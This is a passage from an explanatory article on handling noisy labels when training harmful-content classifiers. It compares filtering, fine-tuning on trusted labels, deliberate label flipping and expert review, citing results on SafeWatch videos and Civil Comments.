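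In an ablation, the guard's average accuracy across seven categories was 76.7% when trained on the filtered videos, 73.9% on all the unfiltered ones, and 73.0% on a random subset that matched the filtered set in size and class shares. The gain therefore comes from which videos the filter chose. But the ablation gives only averages, and the test set has just 26 videos of illegal activities, so the effect on rare categories is uncertain.

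The number of correctly labelled videos that the filter discarded is also unknown. Two graduate students checked 100 of the videos it kept and largely agreed with the labels, but nobody checked the discarded ones. Nahin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the discarded videos may have been labelled correctly. Many must have been, unless about 60% of SafeWatch's labels were wrong. If a fifth of SafeWatch's labels were wrong, at least two thirds of the discarded labels were right. A useful audit would sample the discarded videos in each category, because losing 1,000 correctly labelled safe videos matters much less than losing 500 correctly labelled videos of illegal activities.

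### A small trusted set and a large noisy one

Trusted labels can also take part in training directly. Nanda and colleagues worked with Civil Comments, keeping the human labels for 46,232 comments and giving another 878,620 comments labels from deliberately undertrained models. They then trained BERT in several ways and measured AUC against human labels:

| Training data and method | AUC |
|---|---|
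| Human labels only | 0.942–0.943 |
| All labels, treated alike | 0.942–0.943 |
| All labels, with a separate output for each source | 0.947 |
| All labels first, then human labels only | 0.949 |

Adding 19 times as many noisy labels to the human labels did not improve performance when training treated both kinds the same. Training on all the labels and then fine-tuning on the human ones gave a higher AUC than training on the human labels alone or on both together. Fine-tuning also brought every method, including loss correction, to almost the same AUC. Because AUC measures ranking, this gain shows that the human labels improved the ranking.

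The gain over treating all labels alike depended heavily on how accurate the noisy labels were. When the researchers raised that accuracy from 95% to 95.5%, the gain shrank from 0.6 points of AUC to 0.1. This sensitivity surprised them, and they advise caution about applying their results elsewhere.

The final stage didn't remove the bias against comments that mention identity groups. Under every method, a harmless comment that mentioned such a group scored higher than one that didn't about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased classifier. Training on the human labels alone gave slightly less bias than the other methods. The human labels have the same bias to a lesser degree, so using them as the trusted set can't correct it.

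Rarity limits this remedy because a random set of 46,232 messages would contain about 46 positives at a base rate of 0.1%. A team would have to use active selection to collect more positives, which makes the trusted set less representative of traffic.

### Flipping labels on purpose

The method in *Learning Imbalanced Data with Beneficial Label Noise* deliberately adds wrong labels. It first trains a classifier to score how much each example resembles the small class. It then relabels large-class examples with unusually high scores as small-class and trains a new classifier on the result. In one test with handwritten digits, where the rare digits had 30 examples each and the common ones had 200 times as many, the method raised accuracy from 89.9% to 94.8%.

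This seems to contradict the finding that false labels ruin a rare class, but the flips are in a different place. Suppose the chance of flipping a negative equals η, the probability that content like it is harmful. A positive label then has probability

η + (1 − η)η = η(2 − η)

The probability that a message is labeled harmful rises steadily with η, the probability that it is harmful, so the ideal ranking is unchanged. The labeling probability reaches one half when η is 0.29, so a classifier with a cutoff of 0.5 now flags every message that is at least 29% likely to be harmful. Obviously harmless messages, with η near zero, almost never get a false label.

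In the running example, such flips could not outnumber the 1,000 harmful messages. The careless annotators produced a similar number of false labels, 990, but scattered them over all the harmless traffic, where they mark ordinary messages as harmful. Deliberate flips fall on messages that were already ambiguous, and their main effect is the same as lowering the cutoff, which is simpler when developers can see the scores.

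The method also needs reasonably good initial labels. If annotators consistently mislabel harmless messages in one dialect as harmful, the first classifier will give other such messages high scores, and the method will relabel more of them as harmful.

### Which remedies restore the ranking

A remedy can restore a damaged ranking only if it removes wrong labels, adds correct ones or keeps the network from memorising errors. By that standard, the remedies compare as follows:

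| Remedy | Effect on the ranking | Trusted labels needed | Main risk for rare positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting low-loss examples | Can improve it, if done within each class | Enough to estimate contamination | Discards correct labels |
| Loss correction | Little; mostly moves the cutoff | Enough to measure *m* and *f* | A small error in *f* erases weak signals |
| Positive-unlabelled learning | Can improve it | Verified examples of one class | Verified examples may be unrepresentative |
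| Filtering with a language model | Can improve it where the model recognises the harm | None, but an audit is wise | Turns the model's blind spots into wrong labels |
| Filtering by influence | Probably improves it | A validation set that covers every kind of harm | Drops kinds that the validation set lacks |
| Finishing on trusted labels | Improved it slightly in one study | Thousands | Random samples contain few positives |
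| Deliberate flipping | None in theory; moves the cutoff | Good labels at the start | Reinforces existing bias |

Checking positive labels by hand takes relatively little work when positives are rare. In the running example, experts could more than double the value of the positive class by reviewing the 1,790 messages labelled positive, less than 2% of the dataset. At a base rate of 0.1%, reviewing 1,079 labelled positives would raise the value of the class from about 6 clean examples to 80. Replacing the labels automatically, as Qwen Team did, costs less, but the accuracy of the new labels depends on the model that assigns them.

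The 200 missed positives are harder to recover, because only about one in 490 labelled negatives is harmful. Experts could review the 1,000 labelled negatives that the classifier scores highest. They would find about 190 of the missed positives if *D* is 4, but only about 70 if *D* is 2. The missed positives left in the data would be the ones that the classifier is worst at recognising.
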